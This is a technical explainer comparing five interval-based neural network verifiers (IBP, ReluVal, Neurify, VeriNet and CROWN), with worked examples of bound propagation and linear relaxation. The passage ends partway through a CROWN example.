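# Comparing five interval-based neural network verifiers: IBP, ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN

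## What do these five tools compute?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about a neural network for every input in a chosen set. Testing cannot do this, because each test covers one input and even a small region contains infinitely many. A typical statement is that an image classifier's output stays the same when the pixels change within some small range. Another is that a network steering an aircraft turns left whenever an intruder comes from the right.

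Many verifiers reach such a proof by computing bounds, which are numbers that the network's outputs cannot fall below or rise above while the inputs stay in the set. IBP (interval bound propagation), ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN all compute such bounds and date from 2018 to 2020. On the same network, they can give different bounds and take very different amounts of time. Only one study, Meyer's *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021), has run all five side by side, comparing each with a new sixth method.

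### The bounding problem

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Layer i takes the list xᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then xᵢ = φ(zᵢ).

The matrix Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and the vector bᵢ its biases. Training fixes both before verification starts. Each entry of zᵢ is one neuron's pre-activation, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a bias. The activation function φ then acts on each entry separately. Without φ, the whole network would reduce to a single linear expression, whose exact range is easy to compute. Most verifiers assume that the last layer has no activation function, because an increasing function does not change which output is largest. Meyer keeps the last layer's activation function because some of the functions in that study are not increasing.

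An input box gives each input variable an interval of allowed values. The task is to return output bounds, an interval for each output that contains every value the network can produce on the box. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) writes the box as the set of all x with ℓ ≤ x ≤ u. A bounding method must find a and b such that a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in the box.

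Bounds that meet this condition are sound. They may be far too wide, but they never exclude an output that the network can reach. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for checking neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, recomputes the bounds that an outside verifier supplies. It accepts bounds looser than its own, but rejects tighter ones unless it can prove them. In ordinary software, rounding can weaken the guarantee of soundness. LeCates and Wu point out that the guarantees of their program, Luna, hold only up to floating-point rounding error, and that other leading tools use the same arithmetic.

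Tightness is how closely the output bounds enclose the true output range. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ReluVal, shows the effect of loose bounds on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are the distance x to an intruding aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. The output is a steering angle, and any angle up to 20 is safe. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Both hidden values are positive for all inputs in these ranges, so the activation function (ReLU, which changes only negative numbers) does not affect them.

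Bounding each neuron separately puts the first hidden value between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so the output lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. These bounds are sound, but they are too loose to prove the network safe, because 22 is above 20. The output cannot actually reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, while the second drops to 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. Subtracting the second neuron's formula from the first's before computing bounds gives x + 2y, which ranges from 6 to 16, so the network is safe.

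A verifier that has only the loose interval must answer "unknown". Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* that this can happen even when the property is true. The loose interval would have been enough for a threshold of 25, so how tight the bounds need to be depends on the property.

Computing the exact range every time would avoid loose bounds, but it can be very slow. For ReLU networks, deciding such properties exactly is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, and in practice an exact verifier's worst-case running time grows exponentially. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, reports that Reluplex, an early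 exact verifier, could need several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons. Approximate bounds are faster to compute but looser.

### The activation functions

How closely a method can bound a neuron depends a good deal on the shape of φ. Five functions matter for the comparison.

| Function | φ(z) | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | piecewise linear, convex |
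| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | S-shaped, rising from 0 to 1 |
| TanH (hyperbolic tangent) | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | S-shaped, rising from −1 to 1 |
| ELU (exponential linear unit) | eᶻ − 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise z | convex, increasing |
| SiLU (sigmoid linear unit, or Swish) | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | non-monotone |

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If a neuron's pre-activation bounds are both positive or both negative, the neuron is linear over that interval and adds no new error. The error comes from unstable neurons, whose lower bound is negative and upper bound is positive. The other four functions are curved, so replacing them with straight lines loses some accuracy on any interval where they bend.

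*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020), the VeriNet paper, defines an S-shaped function as one that bends upward left of zero and downward right of it, with a slope that is never negative and is the same at z and −z. ELU bends only upward, so it is convex, meaning that a line joining two points of its graph never passes below the graph between them.

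Unlike the other activation functions, SiLU is not monotonic. It decreases to a minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.2785, then increases. A monotonic function's values at the two ends of an interval bound all its values in between, but SiLU's may not. On the interval from −4 to 0, its end values are about −0.07 and 0, so a method that checked only the ends would miss the minimum and return unsound bounds. According to Meyer, none of the five tools handles SiLU without modification, and ReluVal and Neurify handle only piecewise linear functions.

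### Bounding step and full verifier

When bounds are too loose to settle a property, a verifier can use refinement, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one. In the steering example, the verifier can split the range of the angle y at 3 and run the same method on each half, still bounding each neuron separately. For y between 1 and 3, the hidden values lie in [11, 21] and [5, 9], so the output lies in [2, 16]. For y between 3 and 5, the hidden values lie in [17, 27] and [7, 11], so the output lies in [6, 20]. The output does not exceed 20 in either half, so the network is safe.

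Splitting the input box becomes impractical when there are hundreds of inputs, so many verifiers split neurons instead. They handle positive and negative pre-activations of a ReLU as separate cases, and the neuron is linear in each. Some verifiers keep splitting until they find a proof or a real counterexample. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a method complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. A bounding step alone is sound but incomplete.

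Three of the five tools are full verifiers built around a bounding step. Wang and colleagues made ReluVal in 2018 to check security properties of ReLU networks, mainly in aircraft collision avoidance. It does not use the general-purpose logic solvers that earlier verifiers depended on. When its bounds are inconclusive, ReluVal splits the input box in two and computes new bounds for each half.

The same group followed it within months with Neurify, designed for networks ten times larger than existing tools could handle (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*). Neurify computes tighter bounds, splits individual neurons and passes the resulting linear constraints to a solver. It also rounds its numbers outward so that floating-point error cannot make a bound unsound.

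Henriksen and Lomuscio, at Imperial College London, built VeriNet in 2020 for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, and extended the approach from ReLU to sigmoid and TanH. They combined the bounding step with a rule for choosing which neuron to split and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. VeriNet is sound and complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and TanH networks.

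IBP and CROWN are bounding methods that their inventors intended for other purposes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind used IBP to train image classifiers whose robustness is easy to prove (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2018). They adapted it from interval arithmetic that earlier verifiers had used. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which matters when training needs new bounds at every step.

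Zhang and colleagues devised CROWN in the same year. For a given input, it finds a size of disturbance that provably cannot change a classifier's answer. They designed it for general activation functions and worked out the details for ReLU, TanH, sigmoid and arctangent.

IBP and CROWN have since become parts of larger verifiers. Luna, for example, first runs IBP to find the unstable neurons, then runs CROWN, which takes more computation, on those. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT get their bounds from α-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that tunes its lines by gradient descent. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that these two verifiers came first and second in the 2025 round of the field's annual contest.

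A comparison may test the bounding step or the whole tool, and the two kinds of test can give different results. Meyer reprogrammed each of the five bounding methods in Matlab and left out all refinement, so that study tests only the bounding step. The competition tests whole tools. In 2025 a tool earned 10 points for each property it correctly proved or refuted within the time limit, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for "unknown". The width of its bounds was not scored, so a verifier with mediocre bounds and very fast splitting could do well there and badly in a study like Meyer's. ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet did not enter that year.

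### Output width and runtime

Output width and runtime measure how well a method performs the bounding step. Output width is the size of the output bounds. Meyer reduces it to one number with the 2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared widths of the output intervals. With a single output, this is the length of the interval, so in the steering example it is 22 for the loose bounds and 10 for the exact range. The exact range of a large network is unknown, but every sound interval contains it, so the narrower of two sound intervals for the same output overestimates the range by less. Runtime is the time a method takes to produce its bounds, and it depends on the method, the programming language and the hardware.

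Interval width and runtime are useful measures only when considered together. An exact method would always win on width alone, even on networks where it would take longer than a lifetime to finish. Ranking by runtime alone would favor trivial bounds such as [0, 1], which is sound for every output of a network that ends in a sigmoid layer and requires no computation. Studies therefore tend to report both measures, as *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) does for IBP, CROWN and two other methods.

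Refinement also affects the trade-off between speed and tightness. A bounding step that runs four times as fast can cover four sub-boxes in the time a slower one needs for the whole box, and its combined bounds may be tighter, depending on the network and the property. Tightness also depends on how the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP's bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks but tight on networks trained with IBP.

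Exact bounds on each output can still fail to prove a true property. Suppose a classifier's two outputs are t + 1 and t, where t can be anything from −1 to 1. The first output is always larger by 1, but the exact intervals, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], overlap, so no method can prove from these intervals alone that the first output is always larger. Luna avoids this problem by adding a final linear layer that computes the difference between the outputs, then bounding that difference. Gowal and colleagues fold the same subtraction into the network's last layer. Meyer's width measure is computed for each output separately, so it captures how well a method bounds each output but can miss how well it would separate two classes.

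## How do IBP and ReluVal bound a network with intervals?

IBP and ReluVal both start from the input box and compute bounds one layer at a time. IBP gives each neuron a static interval, a pair of numbers that the neuron's value always lies between. ReluVal gives each neuron a symbolic interval, a pair of linear expressions in the network's inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above. Most of IBP's looseness arises because static intervals don't record how a neuron's value depends on the inputs.

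### IBP's rule

A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias. Suppose the k-th incoming value lies between ℓₖ and uₖ. To get the smallest possible sum, IBP makes each product as small as possible, using ℓₖ if the weight is positive and uₖ if it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. To get the largest possible sum, it uses the other endpoint of each interval.

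For a whole layer, let W⁺ be the weight matrix with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ the same matrix with zeros in place of its positive entries. The pre-activation bounds are

lower = W⁺ℓ + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻ℓ + b.

If the activation function never decreases, IBP applies it to both bounds, so ReLU turns [−3, 3] into [0, 3]. (SiLU does decrease on part of its range, and Meyer had to extend the rule to cover it.)

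The name "interval bound propagation" comes from Gowal and colleagues. Meyer instead cites Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) for the same rule. Their paper, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, bounds networks that control physical systems, such as a car's adaptive cruise control, and writes the rule out weight by weight.

Gowal and colleagues prefer to describe each interval by its midpoint m and its radius r, which is half its width. The rule for a layer then becomes

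new midpoint = Wm + b

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. This form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four, which is why IBP costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network. At each activation function the method switches back to end points.

The steering network from the previous section takes a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5], so the midpoints are 5 and 3 and the radii are 1 and 2. The hidden neuron 2x + 3y has midpoint 19 and radius 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, so its interval is [11, 27]. The hidden neuron x + y has midpoint 8 and radius 3, so its interval is [5, 11]. The output subtracts the second neuron from the first. Its midpoint is 19 − 8 = 11, but its radius is 8 + 3 = 11, because |W| replaces the weight −1 with 1. The resulting interval, [0, 22], is looser than the true range, [6, 16].

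### The dependency problem

IBP's rule always adds radii. Subtracting one neuron from another shifts the midpoint but never narrows the interval, even when the two neurons rise and fall together and their difference hardly changes.

The smallest example in the ReluVal paper ignores activation functions and has a single input x between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum. The output equals x, so its true range is [0, 1]. IBP bounds the first neuron by [0, 2] and the second by [−1, 0], then adds these intervals to get [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem, a term from interval arithmetic, because the method treats two quantities as independent although both depend on the same input.

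IBP's interval for each neuron in the first hidden layer is exact, because the inputs in a box vary independently of each other. Error enters at the next layer, where IBP assumes that the hidden neurons can take any combination of values from their intervals. IBP repeats this assumption at each later layer, using intervals that may already be too wide.

Xiang and colleagues prove that IBP's output interval is at most as wide as the widest input interval multiplied by one factor per layer. Each factor is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU) times the norm of the layer's weight matrix, which can be taken as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the steering network, the factors are 5 and 2 and the widest input interval has width 4, so the limit is 40. The actual width is 22. The limit is crude, but it multiplies from layer to layer, as the interval widths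 tend to do. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each would allow the output interval to be 1,024 times as wide as the widest input interval. Le and colleagues observe that on deep networks IBP's bounds often become vacuous, meaning too wide to prove anything.

### ReluVal's symbolic intervals

ReluVal avoids part of this loss by postponing the numbers. In the first layer, a neuron's lower and upper expressions are the same, namely the neuron's own formula, such as 2x + 3y. In each later layer, ReluVal combines the expressions from the layer before with the sign rule that IBP uses for numbers:

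new lower expression = W⁺(lower expressions) + W⁻(upper expressions) + b

new upper expression = W⁺(upper expressions) + W⁻(lower expressions) + b.

Terms that contain the same input can now cancel. In the small example, both of the output's expressions are 2x − x = x, which gives the exact range [0, 1]. In the steering network, both are x + 2y, which gives the exact range [6, 16].

ReluVal replaces an expression with its smallest or largest value on the input box when it reports the output bounds or checks whether a ReLU is active. This step is called concretisation. The smallest value of a linear expression is its value at the midpoint of the box minus its radius, and the largest is the midpoint value plus its radius, where the radius is the sum of each input's radius times the absolute value of its coefficient. For x + 2y, the midpoint value is 11 and the radius is 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, so the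 bounds are 6 and 16.

The difficulty lies in passing an expression through ReLU, because the result may no longer be linear. ReluVal distinguishes three cases, and the third has two variants:

| Case | New lower expression | New upper expression |
|---|---|---|
| Always active: the lower expression is never negative on the box | unchanged | unchanged |
| Never active: the upper expression is never positive | 0 | 0 |
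| Undecided, but the upper expression is never negative | 0 | unchanged |
| Undecided, and the upper expression can be negative | 0 | its largest value on the box, as a constant |

In the first two cases ReluVal adds no error. In the undecided cases, 0 is a safe lower bound because ReLU never returns a negative number. The upper expression is safe to keep if it never drops below zero, because ReLU would leave it unchanged. If it can drop below zero, it could give an upper bound of, for example, −2 when the neuron's output is 0, so ReluVal uses the constant instead.

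The table follows Liu and colleagues, who state the rules most exactly. The ReluVal paper is unclear about when the upper expression is kept. The Neurify paper, by the same group, summarises the method more simply and gives every undecided neuron the interval from 0 to its constant upper bound. The two versions agree in the first hidden layer, where the lower and upper expressions are identical, so if one can be negative the other can too. In deeper layers the two expressions can differ. Suppose x lies in [4, 6] and a neuron has lower expression x − 5 and upper expression x + 1. The first ranges over [−1, 1] and the second over [5, 7], so ReluVal treats the neuron as undecided. The rule of Liu and colleagues keeps x + 1 as the upper expression, while the Neurify summary replaces it with 7.

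ReluVal needs more memory than IBP because it stores two expressions per neuron instead of two numbers. For an image with 784 pixels, each expression has 784 coefficients and a constant, so ReluVal stores 1,570 numbers per neuron.

### What concretisation loses

Suppose we change the bias of the second hidden neuron in the steering network to −8, so that it computes x + y − 8. Its pre-activation now ranges over [−3, 3], which makes the neuron unstable. ReluVal therefore replaces its lower expression with 0 and its upper expression with 3, losing the dependence on x and y.

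The first hidden neuron is still always active, so it keeps the expression 2x + 3y. Subtracting the second neuron gives the output a lower expression of 2x + 3y − 3 and an upper expression of 2x + 3y, so the output bounds are [8, 27]. IBP gets the same interval by subtracting [0, 3] from [11, 27]. The true range is [11, 24]. Symbolic intervals lose their whole advantage here because concretising the second neuron removes its x and y terms, which could otherwise cancel against those in the first.

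The constant 3 also describes the neuron itself poorly. It matches the neuron's output only at the corner x = 6, y = 5, and the output is 0 wherever x + y is below 8. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues state that concretising one neuron can introduce an error of up to u, the neuron's largest possible value, which is 3 here.

A network with hundreds of neurons usually loses only some of its symbolic information, because every stable neuron keeps its expressions. ReluVal's gain over IBP therefore depends on how many neurons are unstable, which depends on both the network and the size of the input box. With a very small box, almost every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero and the symbolic bounds are nearly exact. As the box grows, more neurons straddle zero and the bounds move toward IBP's. They never become looser than IBP's (the proof belongs with the ordering of all the methods).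 ReluVal handles wide boxes by splitting them into smaller ones.

### Refinement in ReluVal

When the output bounds do not settle a property, ReluVal first runs the network on the midpoint of the input box. If that output violates the property, ReluVal has found a real counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the box by halving one input's interval and repeats the process on each half.

A split may help only if it halves the right input. On the original steering network, halving the angle y narrows the static bounds to [2, 20], just enough for the proof. Halving the distance x instead gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the proof fails.

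ReluVal makes the choice with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input. A backward pass through the network computes an interval for each gradient, counting the slope of a ReLU as 1 if it is always active, 0 if it never is, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is undecided. The tool multiplies the largest possible size of each gradient by the width of that input's interval and halves the input with the highest product. In the steering network the gradients are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the widths are 2 and 4. The products are 2 and 8, so ReluVal would pick y. (It would not need to split here at all, since its symbolic bounds already prove the property.)

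ReluVal can also use these gradient intervals to check for monotonicity. If the gradient for an input keeps one sign over the whole box, the output's minimum and maximum lie at the two ends of that input's interval, so ReluVal can test those two values instead of splitting. In the modified network, where symbolic intervals gave no improvement, the gradient lies in [1, 2] for x and [2, 3] for y. Both are always positive, so the output is smallest at x = 4, y = 1 and largest at x = 6, y = 5. Evaluating the network at those corners gives the exact range, [11, 24]. Meyer's method starts from the same link between gradient signs and corners.

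Wang and colleagues also prove that the bounds approach the true range as the input intervals are split more finely. Cutting every input interval into N equal pieces and bounding each resulting box separately gives a combined output interval that exceeds the true range by at most 2L·w(X)/N. Here w(X) is the width of the widest input interval, and L limits how fast the width of the computed bounds can grow with the width of the inputs. In the original steering network, IBP's interval is 12 wider than the true range. Cutting both inputs in half makes four boxes whose static intervals together cover [3, 19], which is 6 wider than the true range.

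Reaching this bound can take a huge number of boxes, because cutting each of d inputs into N pieces makes Nᵈ boxes. The formula printed in the paper runs over only N of them, which would not cover the input box. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, and halving each pixel interval of a 784-pixel image would make about 10²³⁶. In practice ReluVal splits only where it must, but the number of boxes still tends to grow with the number of inputs. On a network for recognising handwritten digits, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 test images safe when every pixel could change by up to 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. The proportion then dropped quickly toward zero as the limit rose to 5, and more runs timed out.

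Selective splitting also works well for plain IBP when the network has few inputs. Xiang and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts the position of a robotic arm from two joint angles. An earlier method had divided the input space evenly into 16,384 boxes and taken 4.4 seconds. Their method first simulated 1,000 input points, then split a box only if its output interval reached beyond the simulated outputs. It found the same output range with 397 boxes in 0.14 seconds.

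### ReluVal's reported gain

In the introduction to their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals reduced the overestimation of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with a "naive extension", which is IBP's rule. They do not say which networks or input boxes they used to get this figure, and it does not appear in any of their tables.

Their experiments covered 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They also covered the digit network, which has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The average reduction on these networks is a poor guide to the reduction on a different one. For example, the reduction is 100% on the original steering network and zero on the modified one, although the two differ only in a single bias.

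The paper's detailed measurements are of the full verifier. Compared with static intervals under the same kind of refinement, symbolic intervals made the tree of splits 49.28% shallower on average and cut the running time by 99.99%. Time fell much more than depth because the number of boxes can double with every level of splitting. A full tree 26 levels deep ends in about 67 million boxes, and one 13 levels deep ends in 8,192. A moderate gain in tightness can therefore save much time in a tool that splits, even though each symbolic pass takes more computation than an IBP pass. Choosing which input to split by gradient instead of in a fixed order saved up to 96.04% of the running time, and the monotonicity check saved 16.91%.

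## How do Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN use straight lines to bound a ReLU?

ReluVal loses accuracy at unstable neurons, where it replaces a linear expression with a constant. Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN use a linear relaxation, which bounds the ReLU with two straight lines, one on or below its graph and one on or above it. Applying a line to a linear expression gives another linear expression, so the bounds still depend on the inputs after an unstable neuron. All three tools use the same upper line, but they differ in the lower line and in how they carry the lines through the rest of the network.

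### Two lines around one neuron

Take a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l = −1 and u = 2. Its ReLU outputs 0 until z reaches 0 and then rises to 2. The upper line joins the two ends of this graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2). It climbs by u over a distance of u − l, so

upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l) = 2(z + 1)/3.

ReLU is convex, so its graph over the input interval never rises above the line joining its endpoints. Any other line that lies on or above both endpoints also lies on or above this line everywhere between them, so no single line gives a tighter upper bound.

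The lower line leaves more choice. Neurify and VeriNet give it the same slope as the upper line and run it through the origin:

lower line = uz/(u − l) = 2z/3.

Two lines with the same slope form a parallel relaxation. The vertical distance between them is −lu/(u − l) everywhere, which is 2/3 here. Each line's maximum error is also 2/3. The upper line is 2/3 too high at z = 0, and the lower line is 2/3 too low at both ends. Wang and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum error. The lower line can't be raised because it must not exceed 0 at z = 0, and tilting it to bring one end closer to the ReLU moves the other end further away.

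ReluVal would bound the same neuron by the constants 0 and 2, each of which can be wrong by 2. On a graph, the area between those constants is 6, while the area between the parallel lines is 2. However, the lower line drops to −2/3 at z = −1, where ReluVal's constant 0 is a tighter bound because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This drawback matters later for ranking the methods.

The smallest convex region around the graph is a triangle of area 1. Its top edge is the upper line, and its two lower edges are the constant 0 and the line z. An earlier verifier by Ehlers passed all three edges to a linear programming solver, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. A tool that uses only one lower line per neuron can compute bounds by substituting expressions, without a solver for that step.

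### Neurify

Like ReluVal, Neurify keeps a lower and an upper expression for each neuron and combines them from layer to layer with the same sign rule. Its bounding step differs from ReluVal's only at unstable neurons.

In the steering network with the changed bias, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], the unstable neuron computes x + y − 8, which ranges over [−3, 3]. Both of Neurify's lines have slope 3/6 = 1/2, so they bound the neuron's output by (x + y − 8)/2 from below and (x + y − 5)/2 from above. The network's output is 2x + 3y minus this neuron's output. Subtracting the upper bound gives 1.5x + 2.5y + 2.5, whose smallest value is 11. Subtracting the lower bound gives 1.5x + 2.5y + 4, whose largest value is 25.5. ReluVal's interval was [8, 27] and the true range is [11, 24], so Neurify finds the lower end exactly and halves ReluVal's error at the upper end.

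In deeper layers, a neuron's two expressions usually differ, and each has its own range on the input box, so Neurify relaxes them separately. In the table, l and u are the smallest and largest values of the expression that the rule changes.

| Range of the expression | If it is the lower expression | If it is the upper expression |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | unchanged | unchanged |
| Both signs | multiply by u/(u − l) | subtract l, then multiply by u/(u − l) |
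| Never positive | 0 | 0 |

These rules are sound because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. If an expression is a lower bound on the pre-activation, then its ReLU is a lower bound on the neuron's output, and so is the lower line, which lies on or below that ReLU. The same argument holds for the upper expression with the inequalities reversed.

The neuron from the previous section, with lower expression x − 5 and upper expression x + 1 for x in [4, 6], shows the benefit of separate rules. The upper expression is never negative, so Neurify keeps it. The lower one ranges over [−1, 1], so Neurify replaces it with (x − 5)/2. If Neurify used the neuron's overall bounds, −1 and 7, for both expressions, the upper one would become 7(x + 2)/8, which is 5.25 at x = 4 instead of 5.

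Wang and colleagues report that their relaxation cuts on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals do. As with their figure for ReluVal, they do not say which networks or input boxes they used. The nearest measurement in the paper takes IBP's rule as its baseline, not ReluVal. It covers three networks for recognising handwritten digits, with 48, 100 and 1,024 hidden neurons, and 100 random images, each with five limits on how far a pixel can change, from 1 to 25. The average output width fell from 111.87 to 52.22 on the smallest network, from 230.27 to 101.72 on the middle one and from 1,271.19 to 624.27 on the largest. Neurify's intervals were therefore 51% to 56% narrower than IBP's. (The paper lists improvements of 104% to 126% because it divides by the new width.)

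The group's percentages are hard to reconcile with these widths. ReluVal reportedly cuts IBP's overestimation by 85.67%, which leaves about 14%, and a further cut of 59.64% would leave about 6%. The digit networks would match that only if the true output ranges made up more than 90% of Neurify's widths. Nobody has computed those ranges, but bounds that tight seem unlikely when every pixel can change by 25. The percentages may come from smaller networks or smaller boxes.

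Another experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates the bounding step better, because it adds Neurify's relaxation to ReluVal and leaves ReluVal's input splitting unchanged. On the three digit-recognition networks, with ten minutes per case, this hybrid decided 15% more cases on average than the original ReluVal. The full Neurify also ran faster than ReluVal on the collision-avoidance networks. The paper reports an average speed-up of 20 times, but the 15 speed-ups it lists average about 16 and range from 0.8 to 45.

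### VeriNet

Neurify's expressions record how a neuron depends on the inputs, but not which earlier neuron an error came from. Suppose h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], so Neurify bounds h below by x/2 and above by (x + 1)/2. Two neurons in the next layer compute h + 2 and h + 3, both always active, and the output is the second minus the first, which is always 1. Neurify's lower bound on the output is the lower expression of h + 3, which is x/2 + 3, minus the upper expression of h + 2, which is x/2 + 2.5. This gives 0.5, and the opposite choice of expressions gives an upper bound of 1.5. The interval [0.5, 1.5] is too wide because the calculation uses the lower line for h in one neuron and the upper line in the other, although h has the same value in both. This is the dependency problem again, except that the shared quantity is now the error in bounding h.

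VeriNet avoids this with error-based symbolic interval propagation. It keeps one expression per neuron, computed as though every unstable neuron sat on its lower line. The real output of an unstable neuron is then

uz/(u − l) + e,

where e is an unknown error between 0 and −lu/(u − l). VeriNet treats e much like an extra input. It stores the errors in a matrix E, with one row for each neuron in the current layer and one column for each earlier unstable neuron. The entry in row k and column h is the change in neuron k's value when the error of neuron h goes from 0 to its maximum.

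Let s be the list of expressions for a layer's neurons. At a layer with weights W and biases b, the updates are

new s = Ws + b

new E = WE.

To get the lower bound l of neuron k, VeriNet takes the smallest value of the neuron's expression on the input box and adds all the negative entries in row k of E. The upper bound u is the largest value of the expression plus all the positive entries in that row. If the neuron is unstable under these bounds, VeriNet multiplies its expression and its row of E by u/(u − l). It then adds a new column to E, with −lu/(u − l) in that neuron's row and 0 in every other row. VeriNet leaves the expression and row unchanged if the neuron is always active, and sets both to zero if it is never active.

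In the example above, h has the expression x/2 and an error entry of 1/2. Both neurons in the next layer have that same error entry, so when VeriNet subtracts one from the other, it gets the expression 1 with an error of 0, which is the exact output.

Errors often cancel only partly. Henriksen and Lomuscio work through a network in which h = ReLU(x), again with x in [−1, 1]. The network feeds h into two neurons, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), and outputs their sum.

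- The neuron ReLU(h) inherits the expression x/2 and the error 1/2, so its pre-activation bounds are −1/2 and 1. The slope is 2/3. This gives the expression x/3, an inherited error of 1/3 and a new error of 1/3.
- The neuron ReLU(−h) inherits −x/2 and −1/2, so its bounds are −1 and 1/2. The slope is 1/3. This gives the expression −x/6, an inherited error of −1/6 and a new error of 1/3.
- At the output, the expressions add up to x/6, and the two errors inherited from h add up to 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

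No error entry at the output is negative, so VeriNet's lower bound is the smallest value of x/6, which is −1/6. Its upper bound is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. If VeriNet had treated the two inherited errors as unrelated, it would have returned [−1/3, 7/6]. Neurify's published rule gives [−1/4, 1]. Henriksen and Lomuscio report 5/4 as Neurify's upper bound, but they relax two of the expressions over wider ranges than Neurify's rule requires. The true range is [0, 1], which plain IBP happens to find on this network.

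Storing each error as a single number works only if the two lines are parallel, because otherwise the gap between them changes with z. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that this restriction can make individual relaxations worse than Neurify's separate ones, but report that the final bounds are usually much better. The method also stores one expression per neuron instead of two. For an image with 784 pixels, each expression has 785 numbers, plus one for each earlier unstable neuron.

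According to Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, error-based propagation first appeared in Neurify's code, but the VeriNet paper was the first to describe it. Henriksen and Lomuscio also note that the later versions of ReluVal and Neurify use it. A test that runs Neurify's code may therefore measure a different bounding method from the one in the Neurify paper.

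### Refinement in Neurify and VeriNet

When the bounds leave a property undecided, Neurify and VeriNet use a linear programming solver to look for an input that would violate the property under the relaxed bounds. If no such input exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, the tool runs the real network on it, because the relaxation may have caused a false alarm. After a false alarm, the tool splits an unstable neuron into its two cases. Splitting all n unstable neurons would make the bounds exact but could take 2ⁿ cases, so the order matters. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, Neurify finishes one layer before starting the next. VeriNet uses its error matrix to pick the neuron, in any layer, whose errors affect the outputs most. It also runs a gradient search around each false alarm to look for a real counterexample. On a convolutional digit network with pixel changes of up to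 5, Wang and colleagues found that splitting reduced the undecided images from 58 to 12 out of 100.

Henriksen and Lomuscio report that VeriNet usually proved non-trivial safe cases 5 to 30 times as fast as Neurify. VeriNet found each of its counterexamples in under a second, while Neurify ran for an hour on several of the same cases without an answer, so VeriNet was at least 3,977 times as fast on those. These figures are weak evidence of how tight the bounds are, because Henriksen and Lomuscio do not list a new bounding step among their three main changes from Neurify.

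### CROWN

CROWN uses backward substitution, starting at the output and replacing one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. This lets terms cancel before CROWN relaxes the neurons they come from. For example, when the output is (h + 3) − (h + 2), the first substitution leaves 1, so no line for h is needed.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives a small numerical example. The network has no biases, and its inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]. The first hidden layer has pre-activations p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and p₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂, and its outputs are r₁ = ReLU(p₁) and r₂ = ReLU(p₂). The second hidden layer has pre-activations q₁ = 4r₁ − 2r₂ and q₂ = 2r₁ + r₂. The network's output is −2·ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂).

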